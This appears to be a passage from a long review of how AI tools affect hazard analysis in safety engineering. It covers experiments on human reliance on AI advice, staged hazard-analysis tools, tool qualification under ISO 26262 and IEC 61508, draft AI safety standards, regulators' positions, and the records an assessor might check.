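The best evidence for having the analyst and the tool work separately comes from Berger and colleagues. In their procedure, a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. They compared this with ordinary advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

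The ten datasets mentioned earlier contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Four are medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths in colonoscopy videos. In the other six, people judged whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether beer and book reviews were positive, and whether offenders would be rearrested. The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

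The gain comes from the third or so of cases in which the first person and the AI disagree:

| | Share of all cases | Correct with AI advice | Correct with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People's reluctance to change their first answer, described earlier, helps protect them from the AI's errors but can also lead them to reject correct advice. A tie-breaker has no first answer to defend. Out of 100 cases, the person and the AI disagree on 34. People who receive the AI's advice resolve about 17 or 18 of these correctly, while a tie-breaker resolves about 21.

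When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI, because the second person often makes the same mistake as the AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure gained 10.4 points over advice when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so the two would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53% of the time. In hazard analysis, the AI may be right less often than that, which would make the procedure less accurate than advice. No model got above 37% valid scenarios in the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues, though this isn't quite the same measure and newer models may do better.

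A tie-breaker also costs money. Berger and colleagues write that the procedure needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, although the lowest figure in their table is 20%, for expert colonoscopists. The procedure therefore uses between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case, while the adviser arrangement uses one, and some of the gain may come from the extra person. Berger and colleagues also calculated the procedure's results from answers people had already given alone, rather than running it live. A real tie-breaker would know the case was in dispute, which could change how they judge it.

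Accuracy depends heavily on the tie-breaker's skill. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, a tie-breaker from the top third of performers raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points over advice, depending on how good the first person was, while one from the bottom third lowered it by 1 to 3.3 points. A company that tries this should probably give the disputed entries to its most experienced engineer, who would be needed only for those entries.

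None of the data comes from engineering, and every case had a short, fixed set of answers. On an open list of hazards, the same voting rule would discard valid entries. In the design with twenty hazards, eight are on both lists and nine are on only one. If a third engineer also searches unaided and finds 65% of those nine, about six get a second vote and the final analysis has 14 hazards, barely more than the first analyst found alone. If the third engineer instead reads all nine and checks them against the drawings, the analysis could keep all 17. The reconciler's task is to judge whether each entry is valid, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Berger and colleagues did not measure how well people do this, because their tie-breakers never saw the answers they were settling.

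### Committing to an answer first

A company with no second engineer available can still require the analyst to write down her own answer before seeing the tool's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

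| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, apparently in part because they also discouraged people from following some good advice. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice at once chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time, against 67% with forcing. People with forcing still did far worse than unaided people on the questions the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not show that answering first works any better than a half-minute delay.

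People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), though not as more difficult. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that lets its engineers vote on the interface might therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors. The forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking than to people who don't.

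*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested experts, which makes it closer to hazard analysis. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight gave their own answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. By a rough calculation, they accepted one in ten of the items that the AI had flagged and they had not. If the analyst in the twenty-hazard example accepted the tool's suggestions at the same rate, she would usually add none of its four new hazards.

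She might well accept more than that. Only about half of the AI's flags in this test were correct, so the radiologists were right to reject many of them. They had also just been asked about each finding by name, whereas the analyst may never have thought of limescale. Working first protects the analyst's own search, but a plan that relies on the tool to fill gaps afterwards can still fail if she doesn't use what it adds. A colleague who has no list to defend may be a better judge of the additions.

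Both groups took about 190 seconds per image. The radiologists who answered first found the tool useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2. Accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone reached 94%. With so few people, several of these differences could be due to chance.

Neither experiment used an open list. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Timing Matters*, but for arguments rather than hazards. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim (for example, that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse). Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The second group ended up with more ideas, which overlapped less with GPT-4's, but took about 24% longer (712 seconds against 575).

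The study design explains part of the difference in the number of ideas. Participants needed only three ideas to finish, so those who had GPT-4 from the start could stop at three, while the others already had three when they first saw its suggestions. Qin and colleagues also told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were true, but a hazard analyst has to consider this. The lower overlap is the more useful result, because a list that resembles the tool's list adds little to it.

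Later tests of forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to LLMs in decisions, notes that forcing can make automation bias worse. Forcing also takes effort that people may not have. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that the ways of working that preserved understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

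The kind of question a tool asks may matter more than the interruption. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before they saw the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would change if one step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not add to the mental load. Asking both questions was no improvement, and people thought the "what if" question was more helpful. For the tank, a tool could ask the analyst what its draft assumes about servicing before showing it to her. She might then realise that nobody has planned to test the relief valve.

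### When explanations help

Having the tool explain itself may not fix over-reliance. In the meal experiment, people who saw an explanation with every suggestion still followed wrong advice 64% of the time. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. The experiments on hotel reviews and used cars described earlier support the same conclusion.

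Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answer, covering another 50,390 decisions. The tie-breaker procedure was still more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. All three were on hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, and the AI was right 87% of the time. A human tie-breaker there is little better than chance, so people do well to follow the AI whatever is shown with its answer. People beat the tie-breaker by the widest margin, six points, when they saw only the AI's verdict and a statement of its accuracy. They did no better when they also saw highlighted words or examples. Among the dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice.

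Explanations probably help when checking them is much quicker than solving the problem. The explanation "Limescale can jam the valve because hard water leaves deposits" is true of any tank, so it makes the flag more convincing without helping anyone test it. An analyst can confirm or refute "The valve's data sheet requires descaling every year, and the service plan does not include it" in two minutes. A study cited in *AI Watchdog* offers some support for this, as showing people a complete solution reduced reliance on wrong answers more than showing part of one.

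Conversation may work better than fixed text because the analyst can raise an objection and get a reply. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites evidence that such exchanges can improve reliance, but also that they can persuade people to accept wrong answers.

The wording of a tool's advice also affects how people respond to it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the situation, they kept to their own unbiased judgments. A tool for the tank could similarly write "The relief pipe ends beside a doorway" and leave out "Move the pipe", but engineers might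 then make less use of the tool's good advice as well.

### Tools that work in stages or look for gaps

Some tools replace the single draft with a series of smaller steps. The largest direct comparison is a negotiation study, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 members of the public had 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for talks over food aid to a refugee camp. One group had no AI, and a second had a chatbot. A third received a complete AI analysis under set headings, and a fourth built the analysis step by step with the AI under the same headings.

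People with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more of what experts thought a good preparation should include. The two groups with headings covered 2.36 points more than the chatbot group. People who built the analysis step by step covered 3.19 points more than those who received it complete, although this could be chance (95% interval −0.14 to 6.52). They also found the work slightly less tiring. But neither AI nor headings detectably improved the part most like hazard analysis, where people listed what could go wrong with the deal they proposed. Participants seldom asked the AI to verify or challenge anything.

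Fraunhofer IKS has built its HARA Assistant around similar steps. An engineer briefly describes the system, and the tool turns the description into a list of what the system should do. She corrects that list before the tool suggests any hazards. She then removes duplicate and irrelevant hazards before the tool proposes ratings for severity, exposure, probability and how easily people could avoid the harm. For the tank, she could notice when correcting the first list that the description leaves out the householder, before the omission affects the hazards and ratings.

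The tool in *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* goes further and involves engineers in every decision, with arguments and examples for each. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes a stricter process for estimating how likely operators are to make mistakes. Each step has a "contract" listing the documents the LLM needs, what it may produce and when it must stop for a human reviewer. If the operating procedure is missing, the LLM must report the gap and may not fill it with general knowledge. For the tank, the LLM could not rate how likely the householder is to reset the cut-out until somebody supplied the instruction leaflet.

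Other tools try to provoke disagreement. Tetteh and colleagues give their LLM instructions that include principles called "Review Prompting" and "Challenge Encouragement". With the full set of 21 principles, the LLM's average safety score on 20 trick questions rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. The test scored the LLM's answers and did not cover whether engineers challenge them more.

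CoDefeater fits naturally after the analyst's own work because it looks for weaknesses in an assurance case that people have already written. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and a "defeater" is a reason to doubt one of its claims. For the claim "The relief valve will open at 90ºC", a defeater would be "unless limescale has jammed it". In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. Human analysts had already found 123 defeaters. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of these, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

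GPT-3.5 also suggested five reasonable new ones for the drone, including that birds might attack it and force it to use extra power dodging them. Others, such as budget constraints, were far-fetched. Many of the 17 it missed questioned an assumption hidden in the claim. For example, one claim was about detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and GPT-3.5 did not suggest that this might be the wrong signal to monitor. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably miss fewer. If the weakness persists, it would make sense for the engineer to question the assumptions and for the tool to list the ways each claim could fail. Ghosh and colleagues found that questioning assumptions is a useful exercise for people anyway.

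Few of these tools have had a test that involved engineers:

| Tool | Engineers in the test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IKS's staged hazard identification | Comparison with expert work on one small manufacturing case | Quality, completeness and expert effort, with no figures in the published summary |
| HARA tool with reasons for each decision | Yes, in a case study | Benefit to the engineers, without an unaided group |
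| STPA tool from Tetteh and colleagues | None | Safety of the LLM's answers |
| CoDefeater | None; two researchers graded the output | Share of known defeaters found, and new ones |
| Hildebrandt's step contracts | None | Nothing yet, as this is a proposal with a worked example |

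## What organisations, standards and assessors must provide

Requiring an analyst to do her own analysis before consulting the tool helps only if she has the time and skill to do it, and if her employer lets her disagree with the tool. A company can impose this requirement and still give her only one afternoon for the whole analysis. Someone outside the company can check these conditions using records such as timesheets and lists of the tool's flags that the analyst rejected.

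### Time for the analysis

Siddique describes a "time compression ratchet", in which managers see a tool draft an analysis in minutes and shorten the schedule. The hazards that the analyst then misses do not appear in the finished table, so the managers see no harm and shorten the schedule again. Some suppliers and consultants encourage this by claiming that AI cuts certification work by 60 to 80%.

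The best data on this kind of pressure come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (code changes that enter the product). The company reached the target in the tenth month. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly over the period, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the fear that fast drafts quickly ruin quality.

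Human review changed much more:

| Share of code changes with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

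Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely to get a human review and spent roughly 20% longer in it. Volume is a more likely cause of any decline in review, because the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate dropped below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written changes.

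Reverts are a weak proxy for missed hazards. Developers revert a change after noticing that something is wrong, often soon after the code starts running, but a missed hazard can stay hidden until several unlikely things happen together. Reverts also only undo changes, so they can't show that an analyst left something out, such as the householder. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code maintenance problems.

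The delay can last years. Suppose a manufacturer sells 20,000 hot-water tanks a year, and a hazard missing from the analysis causes one tank in 100,000 to burst each year. Tanks sold in the first year are in use for an average of six months that year, so the company should expect 0.1 bursts. It should expect two or three in the first five years, by which time 100,000 tanks are in people's homes. A quality measure that covers only the first fortnight would miss the hazard.

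A company can protect the analyst's time by fixing the hours for her own search before the project starts and forbidding managers from cutting them because the tool finished early. An outsider can then compare the plan with the timesheets, and both with similar projects from before the company had the tool. Siddique suggests calculating the minimum hours from the formal model, but past projects are a better guide, because with the paper's own example values the analyst would need four times the original 40 hours to do as well with the tool as she does alone.

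### Staff who can find hazards without the tool

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes two kinds of struggle. An engineer may produce a good safety case despite struggling with a huge document, its cross-references and its formatting, or because she struggled to understand how the system behaves. A tool that removes the first struggle saves time, but one that removes the second may leave the company with a good document and nobody who understands the system. Bloomfield links this to a principle in Britain's nuclear safety rules, under which he sees the safety case as a way for a company to show its understanding.

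In the tank example, an engineer who has worked out that water at the top can overheat while a sensor near the bottom reads cold will know what to ask when a supplier moves the sensor. If she only accepted a row about this hazard that a tool had written, she may not see that the change matters.

The two kinds of struggle are hard to separate in practice. Bloomfield reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini translated 285 real safety claims into a simple logical form, a task that looks clerical. The translation changed or lost the meaning of 36 claims (13%). In one case, it omitted the words "necessary to support safe operations".

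He also used ChatGPT and Gemini to look for weaknesses in a safety argument. Discussing it with them helped him understand it, so a tool can support the useful struggle as well as remove it. Both found the general type of weakness he considered most important, but neither found the specific one. He describes the search as "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can displace thinking. These are the impressions of one expert, who has decades of experience with safety cases.

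There is little direct evidence on whether working professionals lose skill by using AI. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI use on behalf of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. Respondents named deskilling as a risk, but the study did not measure it. The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these before the centres introduced an AI detector and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

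Hazard analysts could plausibly lose skill in the same way. They might also take longer to notice, because their detection rates, unlike doctors', are usually not available within months.

A company can test how well its analysts find hazards without the tool by giving them an unaided exercise once a year, on a design with planted hazards. It should not read too much into one person's score, since a fall from 17 of 20 hazards one year to 15 the next could easily be chance. A fall from 136 of 160 to 120 across eight analysts is probably not chance, provided the two exercises were equally hard. New analysts should also do their first few analyses unaided, since the student experiment on requirements suggested that starting with ChatGPT slows learning. An assessor can ask to see the scores and ask who led the last analysis.

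### A named person who answers for the analysis

If no one is assigned to check a tool's output, each person can assume that someone else has checked it. A September 2026 survey suggests that this happens with workplace safety documents. TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content.

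Among the 399 respondents who could see how their employer produces safety documents, 51% said it uses generative AI to help write them. Their answers on whether anyone independently reviews the AI drafts depended heavily on their job:

| Respondents | Report independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

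The people most likely to do such a review were the least likely to report one. This may be because leaders assume that a check takes place when it doesn't, or because the groups work for different companies. With 514 respondents in total, the group of safety professionals may also be small. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) converts the 18% into a claim that 82% of workers say there is no formal policy, but some of the 82% may not know whether one exists.

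The reports of harm need more caution because nobody checked them. One in five respondents said they had seen an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-generated safety document, including near misses (11%), minor injuries (7%) and serious injuries (3%). Only 31% of frontline workers could see how their employer produces its documents, so some may have been guessing that AI wrote the faulty one. Several respondents may also have described the same accident. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in safety concerns. The documents were also mostly for existing workplaces rather than new designs.

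The survey included a small experiment on blame. Respondents read about a faulty procedure that had led to a serious injury. If AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56% blamed company leadership or the safety department. That share was 49% if a person had written the procedure and 39% if somebody had reviewed the AI's draft. Leaders therefore have a good reason to arrange a review, but a nominal review would protect them from blame just as well.

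A safety office at Michigan Tech, an American university, warns its staff that understaffed teams reviewing a complex AI-written procedure judge it by its grammar and layout. It says the most dangerous drafts are mostly correct but lack the precise controls that keep people alive.

Besides obtaining a signature, the company should name one person for each analysis who has enough time to check it and the authority to stop the design from going ahead. An outsider can test this quickly by picking three rows of the table and asking that person why each is there. If the only reason given for the limescale entry is that the tool suggested it, nobody has taken responsibility for that entry.

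### Freedom to dispute the tool

If the tool misses the householder and an analyst then thinks of him, she has to defend her idea against a long, well-written list. Siddique's model assumes that she drops some of her own findings in this situation. Her manager can add to the pressure by asking why the tool did not flag the hazard if it is so serious. *Columbia*'s managers similarly demanded proof of a need before they would request photographs of the wing.

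In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) treat both over-reliance on LLMs and unwarranted rejection of them as risks in the engineering of safety-critical systems. (This is not the Thomas who tried ChatGPT on a satellite.) Teams will lose correct flags if they dismiss the tool, and will keep wrong ones if they have to justify every disagreement with it.

The company therefore has to make it equally easy to accept or reject a flag. Its software could ask for a one-line reason either way, such as the page of the data sheet that settles the question. When analysts disagree about a flag, an engineer who is not responsible for the schedule should decide. The company should also not set a target for the share of flags that its engineers accept.

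An outsider can look for signs that people sometimes disagree with the tool. Suppose the company's own tests show that 80% of the tool's flags are valid, and the team accepts all 40 flags in an analysis. About eight of them should be wrong. If each flag has an independent 80% chance of being valid, the chance that all 40 are valid is about 1 in 7,500, so the team has almost certainly accepted some invalid ones.

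### Feedback from incidents

Siddique defines judgment in safety engineering as something people develop by comparing their predictions with what happened. Hazard analysts rarely get to make that comparison, because incidents often happen years after the analysis, when the analyst may have left. Companies also tend to keep incident records to themselves, for fear of lawsuits and of giving away know-how.

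Companies can speed this up by recording less serious failures as well. If limescale jams the relief valve on one tank in a hundred each year, the manufacturer that should expect 0.1 burst tanks in its first year would have about 100 jammed valves in the same year. Service engineers who test the valves would find these long before a thermostat and a cut-out fail on the same tank.

Each report should then go back to the original analysis, where somebody looks up what happened to the hazard:

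| In the original analysis | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| The hazard is in the table with a safeguard | The safeguard failed, or nobody built it |
| The tool flagged it and the analyst rejected it | Under-use, or a reasonable judgment that turned out wrong |
| The tool did not flag it and the analyst missed it | A shared blind spot, or an analyst who stopped searching too soon |
| The description left out the part or person concerned | Neither of them had much of a chance |

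This only works if the company kept the rejected flags. An assessor can count how many of the last ten incident reports refer to a row in a hazard analysis. HSE has started a related national database, described by Chambers and colleagues, and its staff keep adding to it. Inspectors can search it to see whether anyone has reported a particular use of AI before, but it doesn't record the hazards that AI-assisted analyses missed.

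### How engineers qualify a tool

Safety standards already require companies to think about faulty engineering software. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, explain that a tool failure can put a fault into a car or leave one undetected. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, therefore has engineers assess two things about each tool. The first is its impact. Siemens explains that a tool gets the rating TI1 if there is an argument that it cannot introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second is how confident the company is that it will prevent or catch the tool's errors, from TD1 (high) through TD2 (medium) to TD3 (anything less). Together these give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

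| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The company has to qualify the tool at TCL2 and TCL3, but not at TCL1. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* mentions four methods: relying on experience from earlier use, evaluating how the supplier developed the tool, testing it, or choosing a tool that the supplier developed to a safety standard.

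A tool that suggests hazards is TI2, since it can miss one. But the company can argue that an engineer reviews everything the tool produces and will catch its errors. That gives TD1 and therefore TCL1, so nobody has to test the tool. This argument is fairly good for hazards the tool flags wrongly but poor for hazards it misses, because a plausible draft may reduce the vigilance that the argument relies on.

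IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts software tools into classes instead. According to UL (2024), a certification company, class T1 covers tools whose output cannot contribute to the executable code even indirectly, such as a text editor or a requirements or design support tool that generates no code. Class T2 covers tools that support testing or verification and could fail to reveal a defect. T3, the most demanding class, includes compilers. Engineers could reasonably disagree about how to classify a hazard-analysis tool. It only fills in a table, which suggests T1, but if it misses a hazard, the software may lack a function to deal with it. A tool that reviews a finished design could also fail to reveal a defect, like a T2 tool.

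*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework (2021)* points out that the user, not the supplier, is fully responsible for qualifying a tool, and that the qualification applies only to one specific application. The supplier can help by providing a kit that includes test reports and a description of the tool's functions.

### Why an incomplete list is not a malfunction

Testing a tool means comparing its output with what it should have produced. For a compiler, the programming language's definition determines the correct output. The supplier of a hazard tool might require it to consider every command in the control diagram and write at least one entry for each. A list of fifteen true and well-written flags could do this and still leave out the householder, because he was not in the diagram. By the current definitions, the tool would not have malfunctioned, because it met its specification.

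A revised specification could commit the supplier to a tool that flags at least 80% of the severe hazards that experts planted in a set of test designs. A tool that flagged 60% would fail, so this would be clearly better than having no test. But the test would not measure whether analysts using the tool's list find the hazards that the tool missed.

Siddique wants companies to qualify the whole workflow by testing the analysts, the tool, the order of work and the schedule together. ISO 26262 may leave more room for this than the proposal suggests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that the ratings for tool impact and error detection, and the resulting tool confidence level, depend on how a project uses the tool. A company could therefore classify "the tool drafts and the analyst reviews" separately from "the tool adds to the analyst's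 finished list". It could rate error detection as high for the second use and lower for the first, based on experiments rather than assurances.

### What the draft AI standard adds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are writing rules for AI in functional safety. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, already discusses using AI tools to develop safety functions, but it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, goes further. The summary of Part 1 in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists requirements for using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", which could well include hazard analysis.

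Annex C of the draft fills an obvious gap by covering AI-based software tools, including how to classify and qualify them. Siddique criticises it for assuming that the AI always drafts and a person always reviews, and for treating the AI's output as either correct or incorrect and then asking whether people can catch the errors. If the final text keeps this approach, it will cover commission errors much better than omissions.

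ISO 22440 could still change. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it as a draft and gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983. At the same workshop, Charrier (2026) argued in *AI-Based Tooling* for caution because qualification relies on predictable tools, and an AI tool can give different answers to the same question. He concluded that until someone updates the standard, "we need a human in the loop".

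For software, other tools can do some of that human's work. In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) imagines AI writing a car's software architecture, code and tests, with static analysis and test coverage measurements checking the results so that few human steps remain. He presents this as mainly theoretical. Even in theory, it would be hard to extend to hazard analysis, because no program can determine which hazards are missing from a list.

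### What regulators have said

In the documents and actions described here, regulators have neither approved nor banned AI-assisted hazard analysis in general, and have mostly dealt with related questions.

The clearest enforcement case comes from drug manufacturing. SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* describes a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026. The company had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA objected that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, but it did not object to the use of AI itself. The FDA did not have to decide how good a review must be, which is the harder question when somebody has read and signed a hazard analysis.

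In Britain, Chambers and colleagues found that creating health and safety documents was the most common specific use of AI, at 25% of the examples they collected. Some companies used AI to help with HAZOPs. One company reported that GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy, that managers rigorously analysed them, and that it did not use the model for high-risk operations. The database lists "N/A" under assurance for this company, so it does not show how the company arrived at the 90% figure. The sample was self-selected, and the paper does not represent HSE policy.

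The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sounds more relaxed. Its roadmap for AI safety says that AI can also generate the documentation that supports certification. Nuclear regulators give assessors better grounds for asking questions. A document on safety-critical software from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says it is widely accepted that assessors cannot rely only on testing the finished code, because the quality of the process matters too. This argument is stronger for a hazard table, because nobody can test one at all.

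### The NASA review and the case for supervised use

The FAA's remark about documentation prompted NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman to look for scientific evidence behind it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they found 14 works on using LLMs to write, attack or formalise arguments that a system is safe. Eight of these included studies of how well this works, and they concluded that none of the studies showed that it does.

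Some studies tested the LLM on the notation for such arguments, which only shows that it can repeat the manuals. Others, apparently including the CoDefeater trial described earlier, checked whether it could reproduce something people had written. The examples were small and came from academic papers older than the models, so an LLM could have recalled them from its training data. A third kind compared models or prompts with one another, which can show which is best but not whether any is good enough.

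Models have improved enormously since those studies, and a new review might rate their output more highly. Graydon and Lehman's objection about human supervision is more lasting. They write that humans must supervise the LLM's output, but that supervising is a different task from analysing and "we don't know how well humans do it". Automation could make the necessary thinking harder and more tempting to skip. They also suggest an alternative. If an LLM has learned common weaknesses in safety arguments, somebody could list those weaknesses on a checklist for engineers to use without an LLM. A fair trial would include a third group of engineers who use such a checklist.

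Their review covers safety arguments rather than hazard lists, and it found no proof of a benefit, which is different from finding harm. There is still a reasonable case for supervised use if the analyst works through the hazards before consulting the tool. The company risks losing some time to checking and getting a few wrong entries, but it may learn about a jammed relief valve before it sells the tank. The case is much weaker when the tool writes the first draft and the company shortens the schedule to match.

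Recommendations for supervising AI tools are easier to find than tests of that supervision. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied STPA to the use of LLMs in safety work and proposed validation practices and training for engineers, which they say still need to be tested. Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety* reports advice to use AI to support decisions rather than to make them. In the survey it covers, 42% of respondents considered their organisation fully ready to deploy AI. The TRADESAFE figure of 18% with an accountability policy suggests that some of that confidence is premature, although it comes from a different group of people.

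Bloomfield thinks engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but expects that they may later have to justify not using it. In hazard analysis, that change will come when trials show that analysts with a tool find more than similar analysts without one in the same number of hours.

### Records for the assessor

An independent assessor usually sees a finished table. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even if a person thought through one and an AI wrote the other. Siddique suggests that assessors ask how people and AI divided the work, whether there is evidence that the tool was good enough for that arrangement, and where the entries came from. Software can record most of the answers as people work.

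| Record | What it tells the assessor | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| When the analyst saved her own list, and when the tool first ran | Who worked first | She saved 13 hazards at 11:40, and the tool ran at 14:05 |
| The description the tool received, and the tool's version | Whether both started with the same gap | The description does not mention the householder |
| Every flag, with the decision and a one-line reason | How she judged the tool's advice | Limescale: accepted, because the service plan has no valve test |
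| Every entry she added after seeing the flags | Whether she kept searching | The householder keeps resetting the cut-out |
| Hours spent on her own search and on the flags | Whether a real review was possible | Six hours searching, three hours checking |

The last row is often the quickest to interpret. If an analyst went through 58 flags in 20 minutes, she spent about 21 seconds on each, which is too little to look up a valve. A longer time does not prove that she checked carefully, though, since a window can stay open over lunch. Once a company sets a minimum time per flag, its analysts will find ways to meet it. He et al. make the same point about counting code changes. A company's lawyers may also dislike the third row, because a rejected flag that turns out to be correct would look terrible in court. A regulator may have to require these records before companies will keep them.

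An assessor should therefore test a few entries as well as read the log. If 10% of the accepted entries are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. Sampling entries cannot reveal hazards missing from the table, so the assessor can also choose one part of the design, such as the cold-water inlet, and spend an hour listing its hazards before opening the company's analysis.
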